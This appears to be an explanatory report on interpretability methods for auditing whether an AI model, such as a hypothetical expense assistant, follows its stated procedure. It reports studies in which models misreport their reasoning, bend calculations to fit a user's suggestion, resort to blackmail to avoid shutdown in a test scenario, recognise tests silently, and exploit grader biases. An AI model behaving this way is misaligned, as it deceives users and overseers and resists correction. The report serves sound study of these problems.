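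They then varied the number the user suggested. When the user claimed to have got 1, 2 or 3 for the cosine question, Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 and agreed with the user each time. On the square-root question, it kept to 0.8 and 4 whatever the user claimed, although it sometimes added an odd remark about having made a mistake.

When the user suggested 3, Haiku therefore gave the right answer to the cosine question. Its multiplication was also correct, and the only false step was the cosine value, which it had chosen to fit the suggested answer. An expense assistant could do something similar if a manager noted that a €190 hotel bill was within the $200 limit. It might use an exchange rate of $1.05 to the euro because that brings the bill to $199.50.

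Anyone can change the suggested answer without access to the network, and this is enough to show that the model's answer depends on the user. The trace adds an account of how the suggestion entered the calculation, and it gave the researchers a reason to try the test. But they had chosen artificial prompts and had a good idea of what they would find. It would be harder to find the same behaviour in ordinary reasoning without already suspecting it.

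### How the model adds

In a more ordinary case, Haiku wrongly described how it had done a sum. It answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59, and when asked how, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and every step is valid.

The trace showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other worked out the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The graph contained no step in which the model carried a 1.

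Ameisen and colleagues tested the two routes separately. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit did not change, and the last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, but by the same logic the answer should have been 92, so the explanation is incomplete. Suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate size did not disrupt the last-digit route.

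Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add through one process and to explain addition through another. Its explanations resemble those in its training text, and training did not require them to match the method it uses. The researchers repeated the trace on the prompt that led to the explanation and found the same features, so the model had not changed methods between the two prompts.

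The model's false explanation doesn't necessarily make its method worse. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active when the model filled in a table of costs and predicted the end times of astronomical observations. In a citation, it helped the model work out the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, and replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. A memorised answer to 36 + 59 would not be useful in so many tasks. The method could be acceptable to someone who needs correct sums but not to someone who requires the school method, and the model's own account would mislead both about how it got the answer.

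### Where tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they show that tracing can work, but not how often it would work for an auditor checking a particular decision. Even in these cases, the researchers captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

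The method's largest gap is that it copies the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features active at option B, but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right year. In the cosine example, the graph likewise shows what the model did with the user's suggestion, but not why the model attended to that suggestion.

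This would be a serious problem for expense claims, where the assistant has to find the amount, the limit and the receipt in three different places. If the model used attention to match them, the graph could show that information came from the receipt without showing whether the model had compared it with the claim.

Other limits would also affect the firm:

- **Length:** The researchers had not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, and each graph explains only one output token. A set of expense rules and a receipt would be longer than that.
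- **Missing steps:** The graphs show active features. Explaining why a model did not do something, such as open a receipt, usually requires a second prompt on which it did.
- **Unusual inputs:** When the transcoder has not learned the relevant concepts, error nodes take over the graph. This happened with a request for malware in scrambled spelling.
- **Wrong mechanisms:** A transcoder can reproduce the model's activations by a different method. In one case, the graph implied that activating features for unfamiliar names would make Haiku decline a question about Michael Jordan, but it still answered.
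- **Labour:** Anthropic estimated that understanding a graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

These gaps make a negative result much less informative than a positive one. The firm has found a shortcut if a trace shows that the vendor's name pushes towards approval and suppressing that influence changes the decision. But when a trace shows no such influence, the influence may still have been in an error node or an attention pattern. Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that a safety audit that fails to find a problem should change people's minds only slightly.

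### Tracing since 2025

Anthropic's researchers have since worked on some of these gaps. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated feed of the team's announcements, lists a July 2025 paper that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to attribution graphs. An August paper uses a toy model to study how transcoders go wrong.

Outsiders can now use the method. In May, Anthropic (2025) released software for tracing open-weight models, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that accept images, although human experts still had to derive the final circuit from each graph.

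*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses the graph to represent only the difference between a reasoning model and the base model from which it was trained. This could suit a firm that had trained an existing model on its own expense records, since a link from vendors' names to approval would be part of what the training added. However, the paper studies reasoning models and doesn't apply the method to shortcuts of this kind.

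The number of feature activations remains a problem. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of them, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) note in *Circuits Updates*. They tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before extracting features with a sparse autoencoder, which is related to a transcoder but reconstructs activations instead of imitating neurons. In one example, an open model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and wrongly answered 95. Features computed token by token were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Averaging loses detail, however. The averaged features identified the right turn out of ten in 74% of cases, compared with 95% for the token-by-token features.

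Work on newer models has also shown that feature labels are less reliable than they look. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, examined two features that were active when a model named the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green and made words for green more likely in the output. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but the answer stayed the same when they suppressed the second. The second feature was connected to later features for programmers' numerical colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed this feature, the model gave the code for blue.

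The same thing happened with Claude Haiku 4.5 in a fictional scenario where an AI could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Several features appeared to represent desperation. Strengthening one of them made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others had no effect.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether a feature's later connections help to identify which of several similar features matters. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to rank the features in each group by their likely effect on a prompt. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first, and guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that most activated each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and its later connections. The improvement is modest, and the evidence is preliminary because the test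 used only ten groups. An auditor who finds an active feature labelled "familiar vendor" would still have to suppress it to learn whether it affected the decision.

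## What would prove that a model followed a given procedure

Replacing "Texas" with "California" showed that Haiku can use the state to find the capital. The expense firm wants to establish more than this, namely whether the assistant carries out every step of the firm's written procedure and combines the results as the rules require. The most exact definition of a match between a model and a procedure comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal description correctly summarises a more detailed one. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it into a test for neural networks.

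### Swapping one step between two inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, start by writing the procedure as a small causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. They then match each variable to a part of the network and test the match by experiment. Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third:

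S = a + b

output = S + c

Suppose researchers think a group of activations holds S, the sum of the first two numbers. They run the network on a source input, 4, 5, 6, and save those activations. Then they run it on a base input, 1, 2, 3, and overwrite the group with the saved values. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. In the procedure, S is now 4 + 5 = 9 and the third number, c, is still 3, so the output should be 12. The network normally outputs 15 for the source input and 6 for the base input, so it cannot produce 12 by repeating either answer.

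Suppose the network's training examples always contained three consecutive numbers. It could have learned to triple the middle one, which gives 6 for the base input and 15 for the source input. Both answers are right, so tests with consecutive numbers would not reveal this shortcut. But if the chosen activations hold the middle number, the swap replaces 2 with 5 and the network outputs 15 instead of 12.

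An output of 12 would not settle the matter either. Each source number here is 3 more than the corresponding base number, so swapping the sum of any two of them adds 6 to the total. A network that adds b and c first would also output 12. Changing the source input to 4, 5, 7 separates the two:

| What the swapped activations hold | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 5, 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
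| a + b, as the procedure requires | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| The finished total | 15 | 16 |
| The middle number, which the network triples | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

For this reason, Geiger and colleagues require the network and the procedure to agree for every pair of inputs, and they apply the same test to the part that holds c. If each number is a whole number from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, and a computer can check them all.

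Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general condition:

τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

L is the network and H is the procedure. The function ω maps a change in the network to the corresponding change in the procedure, and τ translates the network's activations into values of the procedure's variables. The two sides are equal if changing the network and translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding change in the procedure.

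The firm's procedure has two intermediate variables: whether the amount is within the limit and whether the receipt matches. The firm could take the activations that seem to hold the first variable from a $450 claim and put them into a $180 claim from the same taxi company. An assistant following the procedure would then refuse the claim. An assistant that goes only by the vendor's name would still approve it, because both claims have the same vendor. In a second test, the firm could instead take the activations from a $180 claim by an unknown vendor. Both amounts are within the limit, so the decision should stay the same. If it changes, the activations hold something besides whether the amount is within the limit.

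### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks seldom match a procedure perfectly, so researchers need a score. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output that the procedure predicts:

accuracy = swaps with the predicted output / all swaps tested

If 940 of 1,000 swaps give the predicted output, the score is 94%. When the base and source inputs are the same, a swap changes nothing, so the score is ordinary accuracy. For a task with two equally common answers, such as approve and refuse, guessing would score about 50%.

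Geiger and colleagues (2021) compared two networks that judged whether one sentence followed from another. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the test questions right, and its activations partly matched the logical procedure that had generated the correct answers. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no such match. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies the same method to Llama and concludes that the model uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclical concepts.

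A high score is weaker evidence when the procedure makes few predictions about intermediate steps. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares orders in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, might add three numbers. A procedure whose only intermediate variable was the sum of all three had perfect accuracy at every layer. This result shows little about the order of the additions, because the test swaps in the total from another input and only requires the network to give its ordinary answer to that input.

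An average can also hide the exception an auditor is looking for. Suppose the assistant compares the amount with the limit for every vendor except one, which submits 2% of the claims. If the firm draws its base claims at random, the intended procedure could still score 98%. A procedure that includes the exception would score 100%. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar case and suggest that the simpler, less accurate procedure may still explain more, because it lets us understand the odd answer as an error. The firm would need the intended procedure to specify what the assistant should do, and the one with the exception to predict what it will do.

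### Several procedures can fit the same network

Even a perfect score does not show that only one procedure fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. One method checks that at least one input is true, then that they are not both true. Another checks separately for "A without B" and "B without A" and accepts either. These methods always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

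The researchers wrote down two candidate procedures and searched for parts of the network that matched the procedures' variables. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. They also tried starting with circuits, which are parts of the network that can reproduce its answers on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits, and each could be read as a sequence of logical operations in about 536 ways on average. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of one very small network, most of them incompatible with each other.

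The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 when the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of matches, but only up to about four tasks.

Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ from such toy models, but they think someone would have to show why the problem goes away in them. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits.

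How much this matters depends on whether the rival explanations could predict different outputs. XOR has only four input combinations, so the tests covered all of them, and someone who cares only about the answers could accept any of the explanations. The expense firm can test only a sample of possible claims, so explanations that agree on the sample may differ on later claims. The firm also cannot design a test for a rival explanation that nobody has written down.

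### When the translation does the work

Another difficulty comes from τ, the translation between the network and the procedure. Networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons that also encode other information. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, such as the objects in each pair being identical. No group of neurons matched the intermediate step of comparing one pair until the researchers rotated the activations, describing them by new directions that each combine many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes this method, distributed alignment search, which trains the rotation so that swaps produce the outputs the procedure would give.

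A rotation is a fairly simple translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the translation may be, any procedure for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

1. the possible inputs can be counted, as strings of text can;
2. every layer keeps all the information about the input;
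3. at every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output;
4. the network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the procedure's variables;
5. the network solves the task.

In the addition example, if a layer keeps all the information about 4, 5 and 6, the translation can calculate 4 + 5 itself and then write in whatever activations make the network output 12. The swap succeeds because the translation has done the addition.

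Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, even when the network cannot do the task. They gave untrained language models, with random weights, the task of completing sentences. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". When the translation was itself a neural network, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%.

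One reply is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. With these, the score rose during training roughly in line with the model's ability, as it should if the method measures something about the model. However, Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this restriction. Even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

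Another reply is to test the translation on new cases. In one experiment, the powerful translation failed on names that were not in its training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard also connect the question to prediction and generalisation, and they accept that a network implements a procedure only relative to a permitted class of translations. An auditor who says that the assistant follows the expense rules should therefore state which translations were allowed, and should fix the translation using old expense claims before testing it on new vendors and limits.

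### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

Linear translations can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates an illusion with a toy network that has three hidden units. Suppose that units 1 and 3 copy the input, unit 2 is always zero, and

output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

An input of 1 sets the three units to 1, 0 and 1, and the output is 1. An input of 5 sets them to 5, 0 and 5, and the output is 5. The output normally depends only on unit 3.

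Now a researcher swaps the sum of units 1 and 2 from the second run into the first. The sum has to rise from 1 to 5, so the swap adds 2 to each unit. The units become 3, 2, 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Unit 1 has no connection to the output, so the swap changed the output only through unit 2, which never changes in normal use. But because swapping unit 3 would have given the same result, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the sum of units 1 and 2 carries the information.

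As a check, the paper proposes swapping only the part of the direction that can affect the output. Here that part is unit 2, which is zero in both runs, so the swap has no effect and the apparent success disappears. A remaining effect would have been evidence against an illusion.

Wu and colleagues dispute this interpretation. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argues, among other things, that an explanation found in this way can still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour. That may be enough for steering a model, but not for telling the expense firm what normally determines its assistant's decisions.

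*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a more general check. It compares the learned swap with a swap of the whole activation at the same place. Swapping the whole activation involves no training, so it shows what the network itself can transmit. On the CausalGym benchmark, swapping the learned part typically had two to three times the effect of swapping the whole activation.

To a first approximation, the effects of separate parts provably add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction. In one small model, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. The remaining directions must have moved it back by about twice the effect of replacing the entire input.

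Most of the excess came from the training objective, which kept rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. Interchange intervention accuracy can hide the problem because it records only whether the answer changed as predicted, not by how much. An auditor should be especially wary when a learned swap works at a place where swapping the whole activation does nothing.

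### Necessity, sufficiency and completeness

Swaps test whether part of a network plays a particular role. A claim that this part explains a decision involves three further properties. The part is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when only that part is working. An explanation is complete if it accounts for everything that contributes to the behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez and colleagues measure the first two by replacing activations with neutral reference values:

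necessity = 1 − (performance without the part / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the part / normal performance

Suppose the assistant decides 96 of 100 claims correctly. It gets 72 right when the firm disables the part that compares the amount with the limit, and 84 right when the firm disables everything else. Necessity is 1 − 72/96 = 0.25, and sufficiency is 84/96 ≈ 0.88. The comparison could handle most claims by itself, but the assistant still decides most of them correctly when the comparison is disabled, perhaps by using the vendor's name.

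These scores need a baseline. If half the claims deserve approval, guessing would get about 50 right, so even an essential part would have a necessity of only about 0.48. Barez and colleagues recommend disabling random parts of the same size to see how much damage any such change does.

One measure of completeness is coverage, the share of cases in which changing the identified parts has a meaningful effect. If disabling the comparison noticeably affects the assistant's confidence in 40 of the 100 claims, coverage is 40%.

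Completeness matters most when the firm wants to rule something out. To show that the vendor's name never affects approvals, the firm needs a complete account, because a comparison can be necessary and sufficient on the tested claims while the name still influences approvals on other claims.

### What a replacement model leaves uncertain

Attribution graphs have particular problems with all three properties because they describe a replacement model instead of the original. Error nodes limit completeness because any influence that passes through them is unexplained. They also weaken claims of sufficiency, since the labelled features may reproduce the decision only with help from the error nodes and from attention patterns copied from the original model. Researchers would have to remove the error nodes and the copied patterns to test whether the features are enough.

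Evidence that features are necessary is more reliable, because researchers can suppress them in the original model. If the decision stays the same, the model may still be using the information those features carry, since an error node may hold another copy of it.

Mechanistic unfaithfulness, where the replacement model reaches the right activations by a different method, is harder to notice. Suppose the original assistant compares a $180 claim with the $200 limit, but the replacement has learned that familiar vendors stay within the limit. On the old claims, both produce the same activations. The error nodes are zero, every feature has a label, and tests of sufficiency and completeness within the replacement model look perfect. Tests of necessity within it would wrongly identify the vendor's name as the cause, and the firm would conclude that the assistant takes a shortcut unless it also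 changed the name in the original assistant's input.

Even an accurate graph describes only one prompt, because its error nodes and attention patterns are fixed at their values on that prompt. On the next claim, the assistant may attend to different words or use features that were inactive before, so a trace of a taxi claim in dollars does not show how it handles a hotel bill in euros. To draw a conclusion about both, the firm needs a hypothesis that covers them, such as a causal model of its procedure. It can match the causal model's variables to the assistant's activations on some claims, then test that match, unchanged, on other kinds of claims.

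### Five ways to judge an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that no single score is enough, partly because researchers tend to publish their best examples and often omit simple comparisons. They propose judging explanations on five dimensions. For the expense assistant, these could lead to the following tests:

| Dimension | Question | Possible test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match real effects? | Change each part and compare the effect with its score |
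| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Count the claims on which the identified parts matter |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Write "180 dollars" instead of "$180", or repeat the analysis with a new random seed |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Disable them, keep only them, swap them, and check the effect on unrelated tasks |
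| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | See whether reviewers predict decisions on new claims better with it than without it |

The last test measures how much an explanation improves reviewers' predictions of the model's decisions. If reviewers predict 70% of decisions correctly without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 15 percentage points. This test is stricter than asking whether reviewers find the explanation convincing.

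Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other measures could be equally suitable, that pass marks may have no theoretical basis, and that running all the tests would take substantial resources. An accurate account of the vendor shortcut could also score well on all five tests, so the firm would still have to compare the account with its own rules.

Researchers can test their methods on networks whose procedure they already know. InterpBench is a collection of small networks that its developers built from short programs and retrained to resemble ordinary networks while keeping the same steps. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to explain 84 of these networks. The best agent correctly described the overall task of 83% of the networks, but its descriptions of the individual parts scored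 only 0.59 out of 1.

### Complete and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to explain. Barez and colleagues distinguish several research programmes, including ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely, and pragmatic interpretability, which aims for useful safety measures and uses proxy tasks to measure progress.

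The case for completeness is that the danger may lie in whatever an explanation leaves out. If a comparison with the limit explains 95% of the assistant's decisions, the wrongly approved overcharges may be in the other 5%. Barez and colleagues note that parts outside an identified circuit may handle unusual cases, and warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Researchers may also be able to meet a high standard, because, as Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out, people can measure and change every part of a neural network precisely, which they cannot do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

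On the pragmatic view, an explanation is valuable to the extent that it helps people predict, control or decide things. Méloux and colleagues describe this view and note that science sometimes manages without a unique explanation. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The researchers also cite results on the computational difficulty of explaining networks, which suggest that complete explanations may be infeasible.

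A pragmatic team at the expense firm might train the vendor shortcut into a copy of the assistant and see which methods detect it. If reading the chain of thought worked as well as tracing activations, the team would choose the one that took less effort. A researcher who wants a complete account would object that this test covers only a fault that somebody thought to plant. The team could reply that a method that finds real faults now is more useful than an unfinished account.

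The firm can use partial evidence to find and fix particular faults, and it can reject an assistant that fails a swap without waiting for a complete account. But saying that the assistant follows the expense rules means that it would do so for every expense claim it might receive. Researchers can check all million swaps for a network that adds three single-digit numbers, but they can test only a sample for an assistant that reads contracts and receipts. Even a perfect score on that sample would be strong evidence but not proof.

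## Automated checks that read the model's internals

The expense firm would struggle to trace even a sample of 1,000 claims by hand. At two hours per attribution graph, tracing one output token in each claim would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person.

According to *ADAG* (2026), interpreting these graphs is ad hoc and depends on extensive analysis by researchers. *ADAG* automates part of the work by grouping features that play similar roles. One language model then proposes a label for each group, and another scores the labels. Someone still has to read the labelled graph and decide whether it shows the intended steps.

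Other methods replace that reader with a trained model, which either gives a verdict or describes activations in words. This saves labour, but the firm then needs to know how often the trained model is wrong.

### Detecting wrong steps from their graphs

Researchers at Meta tried to detect mistakes in a chain of thought from the structure of its attribution graphs. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, call their method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, in four stages:

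1. Train a transcoder for each layer and put it in place of that layer's neurons. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, and at most 128 are active at a time.
2. Compute an attribution graph at the last token of each written step.
3. Prune the graph and summarise it as a fixed list of numbers. These include how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they are connected.
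4. Give the numbers to a classifier that has learned from labelled examples to predict whether a step is correct.

The steps came from Boolean expressions (combinations of "true" and "false"), arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A larger Llama model labelled each step as correct or incorrect. For the Boolean and arithmetic tasks, a program also checked the steps, and the researchers kept only those where the program and the model agreed. They also discarded every step after the first mistake in a chain, because a later step can apply valid arithmetic to a wrong number.

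The researchers compared CRV with ten simpler methods. Five used only the model's output probabilities, and five used its activations directly, including two probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. The scores below are AUROC (called AUC in the pneumonia study), written as percentages. They measure how well each method ranks wrong steps above correct ones, and guessing scores 50.

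| Task | Share of steps that were wrong | Best simpler method | CRV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boolean expressions | 0.2% | 58.81 | 75.87 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.45 | 92.47 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.55 | 70.17 |

CRV did best on all three tasks, so the graphs contain information about errors that the simpler methods miss. But the comparison did not include a language model that reads the written step, so the results don't show that looking inside the model detects errors better than reading its text. A language model of that kind supplied the GSM8K labels, but it could see the correct final answer, which a checker in everyday use would not have.

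A graph computed at the last token of a step may partly reflect the model's response to a mistake it has already written. Computing the graph at the end of the previous step instead lowered the arithmetic score to 85.95, still above every simpler method, and hardly changed the GSM8K score. Much of the signal is therefore present before the model writes the wrong step.

### How many false alarms to expect

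With a GSM8K score of 70.17, CRV would raise many false alarms for anyone who needed to catch most errors. When Zhao and colleagues set the threshold so that CRV detected 95% of the wrong steps, it also flagged 79.61% of the correct ones.

Suppose the firm checks 1,000 steps and 5% are wrong. CRV would flag about 48 of the 50 wrong steps (0.95 × 50) and about 756 of the 950 correct ones (0.7961 × 950). About 6% of the 804 flagged steps would be wrong, hardly more than the 5% among all steps. A reviewer who read only the flagged steps would still have to read four-fifths of all steps and would miss two or three errors. With the 6.6% error rate in the GSM8K data, about 8% of the flagged steps would be wrong.

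The arithmetic task has a much better score, but errors there are rarer. The false-positive rate was 37.09%, so in 1,000 steps with 12 errors, a check with the same detection rate would catch about 11 errors and flag 366 correct steps. The firm could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the check would then miss more errors.

CRV also works poorly on tasks it was not trained on. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below the best simpler method, and one trained on Boolean expressions scored 44.37, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks largely solved this for arithmetic (90.51) and GSM8K (70.62), though the Boolean score fell to 65.18. The expense firm would probably have to collect and label mistakes from its own claims before using the method.

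### From detecting an error to correcting it

In two cases, Zhao and colleagues used a flagged step to correct the model. In one, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It found that 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14, when it should have added the other 7 first. In the last layer, the researchers found a strongly active feature associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

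The other expression was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model computed 41, then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 instead and answered −41.

These experiments show that the chosen features could change the next step, but not that CRV can find the cause of an error by itself, because the researchers did much of the diagnosis. The classifier works from counts, averages and other summaries, with no information about what any feature means. Suppressing a feature for multiplication might also stop the model from multiplying when it should.

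The method needs far more computation than the simpler ones because it requires a set of transcoders and a new graph for every step. Zhao and colleagues present it as a research tool, not as a checker for deployed systems.

Even if CRV needed less compute and were more accurate, the firm could not use it to find out whether its assistant takes shortcuts, because CRV learns from labels that record only whether each written step is correct. The step "$180 is below the $200 limit" is correct whether the assistant compared the numbers or recognised the taxi company. It would get the same label in both cases, so training would not push the classifier to distinguish them.

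*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) aims to detect reasoning that doesn't match the model's computation, a goal closer to what the firm needs. Its method traces selected tokens in the reasoning to build a small graph for each sentence.

### Predicting whether an answer would survive changes

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a 2026 competition, tests whether a model's internals can be used to predict if the model, having solved a problem, would still answer correctly after the problem is changed. It uses problems and models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems that solve olympiad-level mathematics.

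Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, define the task formally. Each case consists of a problem X, a model M that answers it correctly, and a type of change Δ, such as rewording. A competitor's system S has to predict whether the correct answer is robust:

S(X, M, Δ) = 0 if M gets most of the changed versions of X wrong, and 1 otherwise

A model that failed on 40% of the changed versions would therefore count as robust, although the organisers plan to leave out borderline cases.

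To generate changed versions of each problem, mathematicians write its solution as a short program. In a geometry problem, for example, the organisers can change the lengths of a triangle's sides and have the program compute the new answer. They can also rename variables, insert irrelevant information, add typing errors, or remove a premise so that the problem has no solution.

In the organisers' examples, rewording one problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typing errors in another lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such drops are.

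The organisers tested two baselines on a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. A probe that read the activations at the last token of the problem was right 58.37% of the time (±7.5 percentage points). A classifier that used signs of the model's confidence as it wrote its reasoning was right 69.23% of the time (±10.13 points). Given the reported margins, the probe may have done little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the gap between the two methods is uncertain.

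The proposal scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026, but no final results seem to be public as of 5 December. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists a workshop for 11 December.

A winning score would need careful interpretation, because the rules let competitors use output probabilities and other evidence from outside the network. A system could also score well by learning which models are generally reliable, rather than how they solved a particular problem. The organisers plan to publish separate results for each model, which should help to reveal this.

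The expense firm can often answer the same question more directly by changing the vendor's name and running the claim again. Predictions from the assistant's internals would be most valuable for changes that nobody had thought to test, but the organisers of a competition can score predictions only for changes they have thought of. A model can also reach a robust answer through unintended steps, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds 36 and 59.

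### Turning activations into text

CRV and the AIMO baselines reduce activations to a verdict. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that turns them into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbaliser, turns activations into text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns text back into activations. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which works as follows:

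1. Take one activation, h, from the original model.
2. Give h to the verbaliser, which writes a description of it.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, which produces an estimate, ĥ.
4. Adjust both copies to make ĥ closer to h.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the two, ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance of activations from their mean)

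The reconstructor would get an FVE of 0 if it always produced the average activation, and 1 if its reconstruction were perfect. The Anthropic NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Untrained copies wrote nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first gave them examples to imitate. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and wrote guesses about what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. The NLA's descriptions therefore began as imitations of these guesses and kept that style through later training.

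In an Anthropic example close to the problem of intended steps, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different answer. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this account.

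### Signs that a model recognises a test

Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks. The rate was below 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai that users had allowed the company to use for training.

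The researchers got these figures by choosing 50 random tokens from each response and having a language model grade the NLA's descriptions of them. They counted a whole response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Under this rule, a grader that wrongly flagged 0.5% of descriptions would wrongly flag about 22% of responses (1 − 0.995⁵⁰), assuming its errors were independent. The very low rate in real conversations is evidence that such random errors do not explain the 26%.

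The measure also changed in the expected direction when the researchers altered the model's activations to make it more or less aware of being tested. More realistic prompts tended to lower the measure. However, one of the descriptions counted as signs of awareness was only that the text was consistent with the format of SWE-bench tasks. A model could recognise that format without drawing any conclusion about how it should behave. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the percentages to compare tests, and they don't claim that a model believes 26% of the time that it is being tested.

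### Searching for a hidden motive

Anthropic used an auditing game to test whether NLAs help an investigator that doesn't know what is wrong with a model. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to seek high scores from its grader. Its training text included a made-up study of the biases in the systems that score AI outputs, and the model had learned to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The investigator, an AI agent, won if it discovered that the model knew about these biases and was exploiting them.

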